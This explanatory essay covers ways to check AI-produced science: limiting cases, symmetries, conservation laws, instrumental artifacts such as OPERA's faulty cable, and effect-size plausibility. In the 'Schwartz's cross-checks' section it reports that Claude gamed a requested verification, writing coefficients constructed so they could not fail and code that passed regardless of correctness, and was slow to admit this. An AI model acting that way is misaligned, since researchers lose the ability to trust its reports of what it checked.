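People make the same mistakes with h. *Damn You, Little h!* (2013) collects examples from published astronomy, including papers that never state their assumed value of h and surveys that treat h one way for distances and another for brightness. The choice of unit can affect results even when nobody makes a mistake. *Mitigating prior-volume effects in galaxy clustering by adopting Mpc over Mpc/h units* (2026) reports that in one cosmological model, results shifted by one to two standard errors when the analysis used megaparsecs divided by h instead of megaparsecs. The researchers had to assume plausible ranges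 for some quantities in advance, and setting those ranges in units that contain h favoured some values of the cosmological parameters over others.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, as it arrived at Mars in 1999 because two teams used different units. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), software on the ground reported the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds, while the navigators' software expected newton-seconds. Both are units of impulse, which is force multiplied by time, so the dimensions agreed, but the numbers were too small by a factor of 4.45. The resulting small errors built up over the nine-month journey, and the spacecraft passed about 57 kilometres above the planet instead of the planned 226, below the minimum of 80 it needed to survive.

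The navigators had noticed in April, within a week of starting to use the files, that they understated the thrusters' effect. They tried to sort it out by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies. The spacecraft's computer had calculated the velocity changes in the right units all along and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. The investigators thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

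## Limiting cases, symmetries and conservation laws

Checking limiting cases, symmetries and conservation laws catches many of the errors that leave a formula's dimensions intact, because each check tests a property the correct answer must have, whatever the derivation.

- A limiting-case test sets an input to an extreme or special value at which the reader already knows the answer.
- A symmetry test changes the problem in a way that should leave the answer alone, or change it in a known way. For example, swapping the labels of two identical particles should change nothing that anybody can measure.
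- A conservation test adds up a quantity that the process can't create or destroy, such as energy, electric charge or the number of carbon atoms, and compares the totals before and after.

The tests also work on simulations outside physics. Suppose an AI agent simulates an epidemic in two identical towns of 10,000 people each, ignoring births and migration. With the infection rate at zero, there should be no new cases. If the reader swaps the towns' starting numbers, their results should swap too. The numbers of healthy, ill, recovered and dead people should add up to 20,000 on every simulated day, so a total of 20,600 would mean the program has an error.

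### Two masses over a pulley

Two masses, m₁ and m₂, hang from the ends of a rope that runs over a light, frictionless pulley. An AI system reports that m₁ accelerates downwards at

a = (m₁ − m₂)g / m₁

A reader can test this formula in a few minutes:

| Test | The right answer | The reported formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | An acceleration | An acceleration |
| Equal masses | 0, because the masses balance | 0 |
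| m₂ shrinks to nothing | g, because m₁ falls freely | g |
| Swap masses of 3 kg and 1 kg | The same size, opposite sign | 2g/3 one way, −2g the other |
| m₂ grows without bound | −g, because m₂ falls freely | Grows without bound |

The formula passes the first three tests, which come to mind most easily, but fails the last two. The correct formula, (m₁ − m₂)g/(m₁ + m₂), passes all five.

Conservation of energy also exposes the error. When m₁ falls a distance h from rest, the two masses together lose (m₁ − m₂)gh of gravitational energy. They gain (m₁ + m₂)ah of kinetic energy, because their speed v satisfies v² = 2ah. For masses of 3 kg and 1 kg, the reported formula gives a loss of 2gh and a gain of 2.67gh, so the masses would gain a third more energy than they lost.

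A wrong formula can pass every test in the table. For example, (m₁² − m₂²)g/(m₁² + m₂²) is correct when the masses are equal and when either is far larger than the other, but wrong everywhere in between. For 3 kg and 1 kg it gives 0.8g instead of 0.5g. The energy test reveals the error, but it is reliable only if it includes everything that carries energy. If the pulley is a solid 2 kg disc, some of the energy goes into spinning it and the acceleration is 0.4g, but a reader who leaves out the pulley's energy will find that energy is conserved at 0.5g.

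A reader also has to choose a case where they can predict the answer. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) gives the example of a block on a slope of 27°. Putting 27° into the formula for the block's acceleration is a poor check, because nobody knows what the answer should be without measuring it. On a frictionless slope, 0° and 90° are better choices, because the block should stay put at 0° and fall freely at 90°. *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) describes this kind of check as a "sanity check game". The player picks a quantity, imagines it becoming very large, very small or equal to some special value, works out from intuition what the system would do, and checks the formula against that expectation. The player should settle on the expectation before looking at the formula, as with a Fermi estimate.

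### The gluon formula

In February 2026, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues used tests like these on a formula that an AI model had guessed. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* studies gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. It calculates their scattering amplitudes, the numbers that determine how likely a collision is to produce a given set of particles. A gluon can spin in one of two directions relative to its motion. Physicists had often presumed that if one gluon spins one way and all the others spin the other way, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation, which leaves out quantum loops.

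The group showed that the usual argument fails when the momenta line up in a special way. This alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no collider can measure the amplitude directly and the formula had to be checked by calculation.

The physicists worked out the amplitudes for three to six gluons by hand, and the expression for six had 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro shortened these expressions for the case in which one gluon decays into the others, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then produced a proof in about 12 hours.

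In this setting, each gluon's momentum is an arrow in a plane, and the arrows add up to zero. Write s(a, b) = 1 if the shorter turn from arrow a to arrow b is clockwise, and −1 if it is anticlockwise. The formula is a product of n − 2 factors:

A = ½[s(2, 3) + s(1, 2)] × ½[s(3, 4) + s(1, 2+3)] × … × ½[s(n−1, n) + s(1, 2+…+(n−1))]

where 2+3 means the sum of arrows 2 and 3. Each factor is 1, 0 or −1, and so is the amplitude. For three gluons the arrows form a triangle, so the turns from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1 all go the same way, and the formula reduces to A = s(1, 2).

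The group checked five general requirements, and the three-gluon case shows what most of them demand:

- Cyclicity. The gluons have a circular order, so it can't matter where the count starts. Starting from gluon 2 gives s(2, 3), which equals s(1, 2).
- Reflection. If the order runs backwards, the amplitude must stay the same for an even number of gluons and change sign for an odd number. The order 3, 2, 1 gives s(3, 2), which is −s(1, 2).
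- U(1) decoupling. Gluons don't interact with a photon-like particle, so the amplitude must vanish if such a particle replaces one of them. This means that the amplitudes for every position of one gluon among the others must add up to zero. For three gluons, s(1, 2) + s(1, 3) = 0.
- The Kleiss-Kuijf relations. These are a wider set of equations that link the amplitudes for different orders, so that some of them determine the rest.
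- Weinberg's soft theorem. As one gluon's energy falls to zero, the amplitude must turn into the amplitude for the remaining gluons, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the fading gluon and its two neighbours.

The soft theorem is a limiting case that a reader can test on four gluons. As gluon 4's arrow shrinks to zero, arrows 1, 2 and 3 come close to forming a triangle, so the first factor of the four-gluon amplitude becomes s(1, 2), the three-gluon amplitude. Because the arrows add up to zero, the second factor is ½[s(3, 4) + s(4, 1)], which is the factor the theorem requires.

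Meeting these five requirements is weaker evidence than it seems. A formula that gives zero for every number of gluons satisfies all of them, and so does the correct formula multiplied by 2. Both fail only when compared with the known three-gluon amplitude. Some of the tests overlap. Guevara and colleagues' example of a Kleiss-Kuijf relation moves gluon 4 through every position among the other four, so it is also a case of U(1) decoupling. They also say that cyclicity does not really constrain this formula, because it covers only the case where gluon 1 decays and can be extended to the other cases by relabelling the gluons.

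The decisive test was the Berends-Giele recursion, a standard method that builds the amplitude for many gluons from the amplitudes for fewer. It is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams, the usual but much longer method. The group showed by hand that the formula satisfies the recursion, which is like checking a solution by substituting it back into its equation. Since the recursion has only one solution, a wrong formula can't satisfy it. The amplitudes for three to six gluons were not an independent test, because GPT-5.2 Pro had used them to find the pattern.

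According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, the physicists spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Within weeks, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended the approach to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, and *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026) built on the gluon formula itself. Other calculations therefore relied on the formula, but that does not mean they checked it.

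### Schwartz's cross-checks

Guevara and colleagues knew which requirements a gluon amplitude must meet. In the project on the C-parameter, Schwartz found that Claude did not know what to check, so he led it through the standard tests of the field. He names two of them:

- Renormalization group invariance. A calculation of this kind contains an energy scale that the physicist chooses for convenience. The prediction must not depend on the choice, so the effects of changing the scale have to cancel between the parts of the formula. This works like a symmetry test.
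- Fixed-order limits. The new prediction added up infinitely many terms of a series. If a physicist expands it and keeps only the first few terms, it must match the ordinary calculation.

Once Schwartz named a check, Claude carried it out in about five minutes. He estimates that a student unfamiliar with the checks might take two weeks for each. Every check exposed errors in the equations or the code. This is one physicist's account of one project with a model from late 2025, but it suggests that the time went into deciding what to test.

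An agent can also run a test in a way that guarantees a pass, even if the result is wrong. Schwartz asked Claude to confirm that its formulas had the right fixed-order limit, and it kept producing documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper. In one of them, Claude described the coefficients as constructed to satisfy the condition, so they could not have failed it. In another case, Claude's code multiplied the ordinary result by a correction factor. This gives the ordinary result when the factor is 1, as it should, but it would do so whether or not the factor was right. Schwartz needed hours of debugging to get Claude to admit the problem.

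The most serious error was in the factorization formula, from which everything else in the paper followed. The formula splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately, such as the narrow jets of particles and the low-energy radiation between them. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to establish that it was the problem. Claude fixed it after a single prompt telling it to derive a new function for the jets from first principles. Quick tests probably won't easily catch errors like this, because a formula that is right for a similar system also has sensible limits and symmetries.

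### A criterion that tracked the wrong property

A reader can test a rule or criterion the same way, by applying it to cases whose answers are known and checking whether it sorts them correctly. A dispute over a criterion that GPT-5 proposed shows how much this test can reveal and how hard it can be to agree on the known answers.

In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian, which determines how a system changes over time, does not depend on the system's state. Physicists call this property linearity. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear version in which the Hamiltonian depends on the state. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that Weinberg's theory would allow signals to travel faster than light.

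Physicist Stephen Hsu's *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025) asks which nonlinear theories are compatible with relativity. Hsu credits GPT-5 with the main idea. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he describes his method, in which some copies of AI models generate steps and others check them. *Physics Letters B* published the physics paper after peer review.

GPT-5's criterion is itself a symmetry test. In relativity there is no universal "now", so a physicist can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and the predictions must not depend on the slicing. Suppose she pushes a slice slightly forward in time at a point x and then at a distant point y. She must get the same state as if she had pushed it forward at y first. In symbols,

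[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

where |Ψ⟩ is the state, δ/δσ(x) is the effect of a small push at x, and the square brackets stand for the difference between the two orders.

Hsu tried the criterion on three nonlinear theories. Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, set each one beside a linear counterpart:

| Hamiltonian | Linear version | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|
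| Built from quantities at single points | Passes | Passes (Weinberg's theory) |
| Links distant points instantly | Fails | Fails |
| Links points through influences that arrive no faster than light | Fails | Fails (the form proposed by Kaplan and Rajendran) |

The result depends only on the row, so the criterion tests whether the Hamiltonian is local (built from quantities at single points), not whether the theory is linear. Hsu's paper did not include the linear theories, which would have been an easy comparison.

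Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argues that the criterion misses the actual problem with Weinberg's theory, which involves entanglement, a link between the states of separate particles. The criterion doesn't cover measurements on entangled pairs. Suppose Alice and Bob share two particles whose spins always turn out opposite. The average value of Bob's spin is zero, and in Weinberg's theory Bob's Hamiltonian is proportional to this average, so it is zero too. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin up, Bob's must be down, so his average is now −1 and his Hamiltonian is no longer zero, however far away he is.

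Hsu's paper acknowledges that Weinberg's theory satisfies the criterion if microcausality holds, meaning that the order of operations at distant points makes no difference. He argues that nonlinear evolution destroys microcausality, so the theory fails after all. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, considers this argument inconclusive and probably wrong. Diósi goes further in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026) and offers a proof that local nonlinear theories satisfy the criterion. The only new term in the condition measures how much a push at y changes an average at x, and by microcausality that change is zero. In *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026), Diósi argues that microcausality survives because, for any given starting state, the evolution is an ordinary quantum transformation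 that preserves such rules. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) also treats Hsu's analysis as rebutted and gives locality as the real condition.

Diósi's argument supports Oppenheim's finding about locality but casts doubt on one of the known answers he uses to test the criterion. Oppenheim counts Weinberg's theory as a violation of relativity that the criterion should have caught. Diósi holds that faster-than-light signalling and dependence on the slicing are different faults, and that Weinberg's kind of theory has only the first. If he is right, Weinberg's theory should pass a test of slicing, but passing doesn't rule out signalling. The status of the Kaplan-Rajendran theory is also disputed. Kaplan and Rajendran designed it to avoid faster-than-light signals, but Oppenheim thinks it fails anyway. A known case is useful for testing a criterion only if people agree on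 its answer to the exact question the criterion addresses.

Hsu replied in the comments under *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), a post on Oppenheim's blog, that the Kaplan-Rajendran theory fails the criterion. He suggested that the conditions might be "more powerful than you think" and said the question deserved a closer look from the perspective of quantum field theory. This is a fair defence of the criterion's usefulness, and Kajuri partly agrees, because the theory's failure is not obvious without it. Hsu's reply doesn't answer the point about Weinberg's theory. The page for *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold, describes the Kaplan-Rajendran theory as a test case driven by a referee, so this check seems to have come from peer review.

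Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all leading models in late 2025, to review Hsu's paper. None of them noticed that the criterion tracked the wrong property until he pointed them towards it. The models may share the same blind spots, but people missed the problem too. The paper had passed peer review, and Oppenheim at first objected in his post mainly that it answered an old question, then added the more serious criticism after a closer look. An expert can fill in the table quickly, but someone has to think of including the linear theories.

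### Whether students test special cases unprompted

Physics education research suggests that people seldom run these tests unless asked. *Observations on teaching first-year physics* reports that first-year students do not naturally check limiting cases or dimensions. More advanced students rarely do so in writing either. *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013) found explicit attempts to check the answer in 8% of 172 exam solutions, almost all of them by limiting behaviour. In *Upper-division student difficulties with Separation of Variables* (2015), 27 of 397 students (7%) checked their final expression, and 19 of these checked only that it matched the given boundary values.

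Exams probably understate how often students check, because time is short and a student can test a limit without writing it down. But interviews show a similar pattern. In *A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration* (2019), no student reflected on the final integral without prompting. When asked, the students could check units and say whether a quantity should go to zero, but they had more trouble with how it should approach zero.

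Many wrong formulas have the right value in a limit but approach it in the wrong way. The electric potential on the axis of a charged ring is kQ/√(z² + R²), where Q is the charge, R the ring's radius, z the distance from its centre and k a constant. Suppose an AI system reports kQR/(z² + R²) instead. This formula has the right units, has the right value at the centre and correctly goes to zero far away. But far from the ring, the potential should fall as 1/z, like that of a point charge, and the reported formula falls as 1/z². In the 2013 research, all five students in one set of interviews suggested checking that the potential goes to zero at a great distance, but only two said without prompting that it should fall as 1/r, where r is the distance.

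A limiting case can also mislead a reader whose expectation is wrong. In the 2019 interviews, three pairs of students wrongly rejected one of the proposed answers because they expected a potential to become infinite as the distance shrank to zero.

The students in these studies were checking their own work, under supervision and without AI. A scientist reviewing an agent's derivation has more experience and may be more suspicious of it, but she hasn't worked through the problem herself, so she may have a weaker sense of which cases to try.

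## Knowing the experiment: recognizing instrumental artifacts

Limiting cases, symmetries and conservation laws test a calculation, but a measurement can go wrong before the calculation starts. A loose cable or an impure sample can still give a result with sensible units and a believable size.

An artifact is a signal that comes from the instrument, the sample preparation or the analysis, not from the thing under study. For example, a speck of dust on a telescope's camera leaves a dark spot in every image. If an astronomer points the telescope slightly to one side, the stars shift across the picture but the spot stays where it was, so she knows it is not in the sky.

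### Ruling out an artifact

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin described the strategies that experimenters use to tell a valid result from an artifact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists them alongside two from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Suppose an AI agent that runs a laboratory instrument reports that a new compound triples the activity of an enzyme. The agent measured this with a dye that glows when the enzyme works. Four kinds of check would help a biochemist decide whether to believe the report:

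- **Reproduce a known signal.** A physicist with a new spectrometer can check that it shows the Balmer series, a well-known set of colours that hydrogen emits. The biochemist can ask whether the agent got the right value for a compound whose effect she already knows.
- **Vary what should matter and what should not.** Hacking pointed out that a biologist can stain a cell or inject fluid into it and see whether the image changes as expected. The biochemist can ask for a run without the enzyme. If the compound still glows, the light doesn't come from the enzyme.
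- **Exclude known sources of error.** When scientists claimed to have detected electric discharges in Saturn's rings, they argued that faulty data transmission, lightning, dust and the planet's surroundings could not explain the signal. This works only for errors that somebody has thought of.
- **Use a second instrument.** Biologists see the same dense spots in cells with ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes, which work in different ways. Hacking argued that it would be an absurd coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. The biochemist could measure the enzyme's product with a mass spectrometer, which doesn't depend on light from a dye.

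The second check would also have exposed the false protein reading that Wan and Zhu took from a laboratory notebook, because a tube of the soapy buffer with no cells in it should have given much the same reading.

Experimenters also gain confidence when a result agrees with a well-supported theory, but this can make them stop looking for errors too soon. The encyclopedia gives the example of Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas, who measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio and stopped looking for errors when they got a value of 1, which matched their model. Others repeated the experiment many times and settled on a different value.

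None of these strategies guarantees a correct result, alone or together. The OPERA experiment used several of them and still reported that neutrinos travel faster than light.

### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

Neutrinos are particles with almost no mass that can pass through hundreds of kilometres of rock. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent a beam of them to OPERA, a detector about 730 km away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. In September 2011, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011) reported that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the uncertainty from the equipment was 7.4 nanoseconds.

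Light needs about 2.4 milliseconds for the journey, so the neutrinos seemed to be faster by about 25 parts in a million. In 60 nanoseconds light travels 18 metres. The group had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres, so an error in the distance could not plausibly explain the result. An error in the timing could, and the timing depended on a long chain of equipment:

1. A detector at CERN recorded when protons passed on their way to the target, where their collisions led to the neutrinos.
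2. GPS receivers and atomic clocks kept CERN and the laboratory above ground at Gran Sasso in step.
3. Every millisecond, a pulse of light carried the time from the surface to the underground detector through 8.3 km of optical fibre. The analysis had to allow for the 40,996 nanoseconds that the pulse took.
4. An underground master clock used these pulses to reset itself every 0.6 seconds. In between, it kept time with its own oscillator and provided the time stamps for the neutrinos.

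The group had checked this chain carefully. They measured the delay in the fibre in 2006 by sending signals both ways, then in 2007 by carrying an atomic clock between the two ends, and got the same answer. Germany's national metrology institute checked the GPS link with its own equipment. The physicists also blinded the analysis by using outdated calibrations until all the new ones were ready, so that nobody could steer it towards a preferred answer.

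OPERA next repeated part of the experiment. The original proton pulses lasted 10.5 microseconds, so nobody could tell which proton had led to which neutrino, and the analysis had to compare the timing distributions of protons and neutrinos statistically. In the autumn of 2011 CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, and OPERA could match 20 neutrinos to their pulses. The neutrinos still seemed early. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) described the test as confirming the accuracy of the timing measurement, but added that the result still needed independent measurement. The test could only rule out an error in the statistical method, because the new neutrinos were timed with the same fibre and the same clock.

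### Two faults with opposite effects

Because the experiment was running, the fibre's delay could not be measured again until December 2011, when it turned out to be 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. Investigations lasting until mid-February 2012 traced this to a badly connected optical cable, which let too little light through. The receiving circuit took longer to register each weak pulse, so the underground clock was 73 nanoseconds behind, and a neutrino that arrived on time was recorded as arriving 73 nanoseconds early.

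The 73.2-nanosecond correction was larger than the 60.7-nanosecond early arrival it was meant to explain, which left the neutrinos about 12 nanoseconds late. Giacomelli (2013), in *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity*, recalls a Friday meeting at which the group in Bologna found that the neutrinos now seemed slower than light, as if they were heavy particles. A young colleague hoped aloud that there was no second error.

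A short calculation shows why the new result was also hard to believe. A particle with mass m and a much larger energy E falls short of the speed of light by a fraction of about

1 − v/c ≈ (mc²)² / (2E²)

OPERA's neutrinos had an average energy of 17 billion electronvolts. To arrive 12 nanoseconds late, they would need a mass of about 50 million electronvolts (physicists express masses as energies), roughly 100 times that of an electron, but neutrinos weigh less than 1 electronvolt. However, the combined uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so the delay could also have been due to chance.

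A few days later, a group from Strasbourg sent test signals through the detector and found a second error. The recorded time depended on when in the clock's 0.6-second cycle a signal arrived, because the clock's oscillator was running fast by 0.124 parts in a million.

| | Badly connected cable | Fast oscillator |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | About 73 nanoseconds for every neutrino | From 0 to 74 nanoseconds, growing through each cycle |
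| Effect on the time stamp | Too early | Too late |
| Effect on the neutrinos' apparent speed | Too fast | Too slow |
| What exposed it | A new measurement of the fibre's delay | Test signals at different points in the cycle |

After correcting both errors and revising the analysis, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and an equipment uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with neutrinos traveling at the speed of light.

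If the cable had delayed the pulses by 60 nanoseconds instead of 73, it would have explained the whole anomaly, and the physicists would have had less reason to look for a second fault. An error may produce the same kind of odd result without matching its size, so a reviewer should always ask how large the error's effect is.

### A check with cosmic rays

LVD, a detector in the same underground laboratory, served as a second instrument. Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce muons, heavier relatives of the electron, and rock usually stops those that travel horizontally. In one direction the mountain is thin enough for some to get through, and a few of these passed through OPERA and then LVD, about 160 metres further on. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, found 306 such muons in data from 2007 to 2012, about one for every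 four days that both detectors were running.

If both clocks were stable, the time between the two detections should have stayed the same on average from year to year. It did not:

| Period | Average time between detections |
|---|---|
| August 2007 to August 2008 and January to March 2012 | 595 ± 8 nanoseconds |
| August 2008 to December 2011 | 668 ± 4 nanoseconds |

The difference of 73 ± 9 nanoseconds matches the delay from the bad connection. LVD's three clocks had stayed in step with each other throughout, so the change must have been in OPERA. The check didn't use neutrinos or depend on the distance to CERN. Each detector could time a single muon only to within about 50 nanoseconds, but averaging over many muons reduced the error.

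The muon average for May to August 2008 was already about halfway between the two levels, so the fault probably began that summer. The physicists' fibre measurements from 2006 and 2007 were correct at the time, but they were out of date by 2009, when OPERA recorded the first neutrinos used in the analysis.

The same 306 muons also gave evidence of the second fault, because their times drifted by 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second within the clock's cycle, close to the 124 that the physicists measured directly. Most of these data predated the announcement of the neutrino result. The two groups had originally set out to match their records to study large cosmic-ray showers.

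In March 2012 the ICARUS experiment, which had its own timing system at Gran Sasso, reported that seven neutrinos from the short pulses had travelled no faster than light. In June CERN announced that OPERA, ICARUS, LVD and Borexino had all measured speeds consistent with the speed of light. Physicists had doubted OPERA's original faster-than-light result from the start, but they needed the checks of the cable and clock and the measurements from other detectors to show what had gone wrong.

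### Misread samples: the A-Lab and LK-99

In OPERA's case the instrument was at fault. An analysis can also misidentify a sample when the instrument works properly, and critics say this happened at the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots mix and heat powders, and its software chooses recipes and identifies the products. In 2023 the group behind it, led by the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder, reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described these compounds as novel.

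The software identified the products by X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the distance d between the layers and the wavelength λ:

λ = 2d sin θ

The detector records a peak at an angle of 2θ from the incoming beam. A crystal's set of peaks is somewhat like a fingerprint. Software can calculate the pattern a proposed structure would produce and adjust the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one.

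In 2024 Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues re-analysed the A-Lab's patterns and concluded that it had made no new materials. They considered the automated fits unreliable. They also judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had given each element its own positions.

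A made-up example shows how a reader could test for this. Suppose a predicted compound has alternating layers of magnesium and manganese 4 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so its pattern repeats every 8 ångströms. A known compound has the same layers, but the two metals are mixed at random in each one. With X-rays of the usual wavelength, 1.54 ångströms, both compounds produce a peak at about 22°, but only the predicted one also produces a peak at about 11°. If the 11° peak is missing, the sample is probably the known compound, even if the software matches all the large peaks.

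The check takes a minute, but only for somebody who knows that metals with atoms of similar size often mix at high temperatures. It can also be inconclusive, because X-rays scatter from electrons. If the two metals have nearly the same number of electrons per atom, as manganese and iron do, the extra peak will be too faint to see. Neutrons scatter from nuclei instead, so neutron diffraction can often distinguish such metals.

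Ceder replied that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did mix, heat and measure the powders. But it doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new, which depended on identifying them correctly from the patterns. Misidentification could also cut the experiments short, because the software tried other recipes only when it classified a recipe as failed, and would stop if it mistook a known compound for the target.

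An impurity can also mimic the signal scientists hope for. In July 2023 a South Korean group claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. One piece of evidence was a sharp drop in resistance near 105 °C. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognized that temperature. The recipe also produces copper sulphide, whose resistance changes sharply when its crystal structure changes at about 104 °C.

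Other researchers then tested the suspected cause by isolating it and by removing it. Physicists in Beijing measured copper sulphide by itself and found a similar drop. The drop happened at different temperatures on heating and on cooling, which is typical of a change in crystal structure but not of an ordinary superconducting transition. A group at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart grew LK-99 crystals without the sulphide, and these were insulators.

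### What a data file leaves out

An analyst who receives only the data, whether human or AI, can't run most of these checks. OPERA's list of arrival times contained no sign of the bad connection, because the connection shifted every time stamp by about the same amount and left the shape of the distribution unchanged. The physicists lined up the neutrinos' distribution with the protons' and found that the two matched in both pulses that CERN sent in each cycle. Repeating such tests would not have revealed the fault.

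An experiment's data can omit a real phenomenon because the experiment wasn't designed to record it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a particle physics experiment whose original design recorded only events that produced a muon. The experimenters later wanted to look for weak neutral currents, a type of interaction that doesn't produce one. If they had not changed the design, their data would have contained no neutral currents, and an analyst might have concluded that these didn't exist. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) makes the same point about modern experiments, calling data collection largely irreversible because later analysis can't recover what the detector didn't capture.

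They also warn that machine learning can lead researchers to mistake an instrument fault for a discovery. Suppose a detector's calibration drifts over several months, and the signal physicists are looking for is more common in the later months. A program trained to separate signal from background may learn to recognize the drift instead. It will do well on test data from the same period, so its accuracy will not reveal the problem. Simulated training data can cause similar trouble if the simulation describes the detector wrongly.

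People who work with an apparatus also know things about it that they have never written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and said that "we can know more than we can tell". He described a light-bulb-blowing machine, imported by a Hungarian factory, that failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

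The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Some of what they learned from this contact, such as the maximum length of a certain wire, could have gone into a paper, but the writers had not realized that it mattered.

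This distinction is useful for judging AI results. Some knowledge of an apparatus is physical, such as how a connector feels when it is properly tight, and an AI system that only receives files has no access to it. Much of the rest is ordinary information that nobody thought to include:

- when somebody last calibrated the instrument, and by what method
- what the instrument reads with no sample in it
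- which runs the operators discarded, and why
- what changed in the laboratory while the data were coming in

A reviewer can ask for all of this without knowing the apparatus well. For OPERA, asking the first question would have revealed that the fibre's delay was last measured in 2007, two years before the first neutrinos in the analysis. That would have been a reason to measure the delay again, though not proof that anything was wrong.

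### AI systems that run experiments

An AI system that controls an experiment can do more than one that only analyses the data. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy chose 278 projects for its Genesis Mission, a programme to bring AI into scientific research. According to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*, one of them will use AI to control parts of Mu2e, a Fermilab experiment that looks for muons turning into electrons. Sarah Demers, a Yale physicist on the experiment, says physicists can adjust settings such as the strength of the magnetic fields and the position of the target. She says tuning such machines can feel like "more of an art than a science", and she welcomes the help.

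An AI system that controls the settings could vary the conditions that should affect the signal and those that should not, far more often than people have time to. For example, it could move the target slightly and check whether the signal changes as the theory predicts. But a system that adjusts the settings to get the strongest signal might instead find those that produce the strongest artifact. Every change of settings can also invalidate an earlier calibration, as the bad connection did at OPERA.

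Demers reports that physicists broadly agree that people who sign a paper are responsible for its contents and need some way to validate what an AI model gives them. Validating an AI-controlled experiment would require a complete log of the settings, including those the system tried and abandoned. It would also require somebody who knows the apparatus well enough to notice what is missing from the log, and people may get less practice at this as laboratories automate.

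## How large an effect is plausible

A result can be too large to believe even when the instrument works and the calculation is correct. For example, an AI agent might analyse a school trial and report that one 20-minute lesson on study habits raised pupils' exam scores by 1.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores among pupils). Most teachers would doubt this before looking at the data, because they know how little a single lesson usually changes.

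An effect size measures how large a difference or relation is. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that a result at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. In a large enough study, even a tiny effect will usually be significant, so significance doesn't show that an effect is large.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, so the lesson's d is 1.2. The correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. For two groups of equal size,

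d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

so an r of 0.25 corresponds to a d of about 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, a randomly chosen pupil who had the lesson outscores one who didn't about 64% of the time. If d is 1.2, the figure is 80%.

Prior plausibility is how believable an effect of a given size is before anyone sees the new data. A reader can use it to set a ceiling, the largest effect she would accept without further evidence.

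### Setting a ceiling

Typical effects in the field are a good starting point. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers examined claims from social and behavioural science journals. They retested claims from 164 papers on new data. The original effects had a typical correlation of 0.25, and the new ones had 0.10, which is a d of about 0.2. The lesson's reported effect is six times that.

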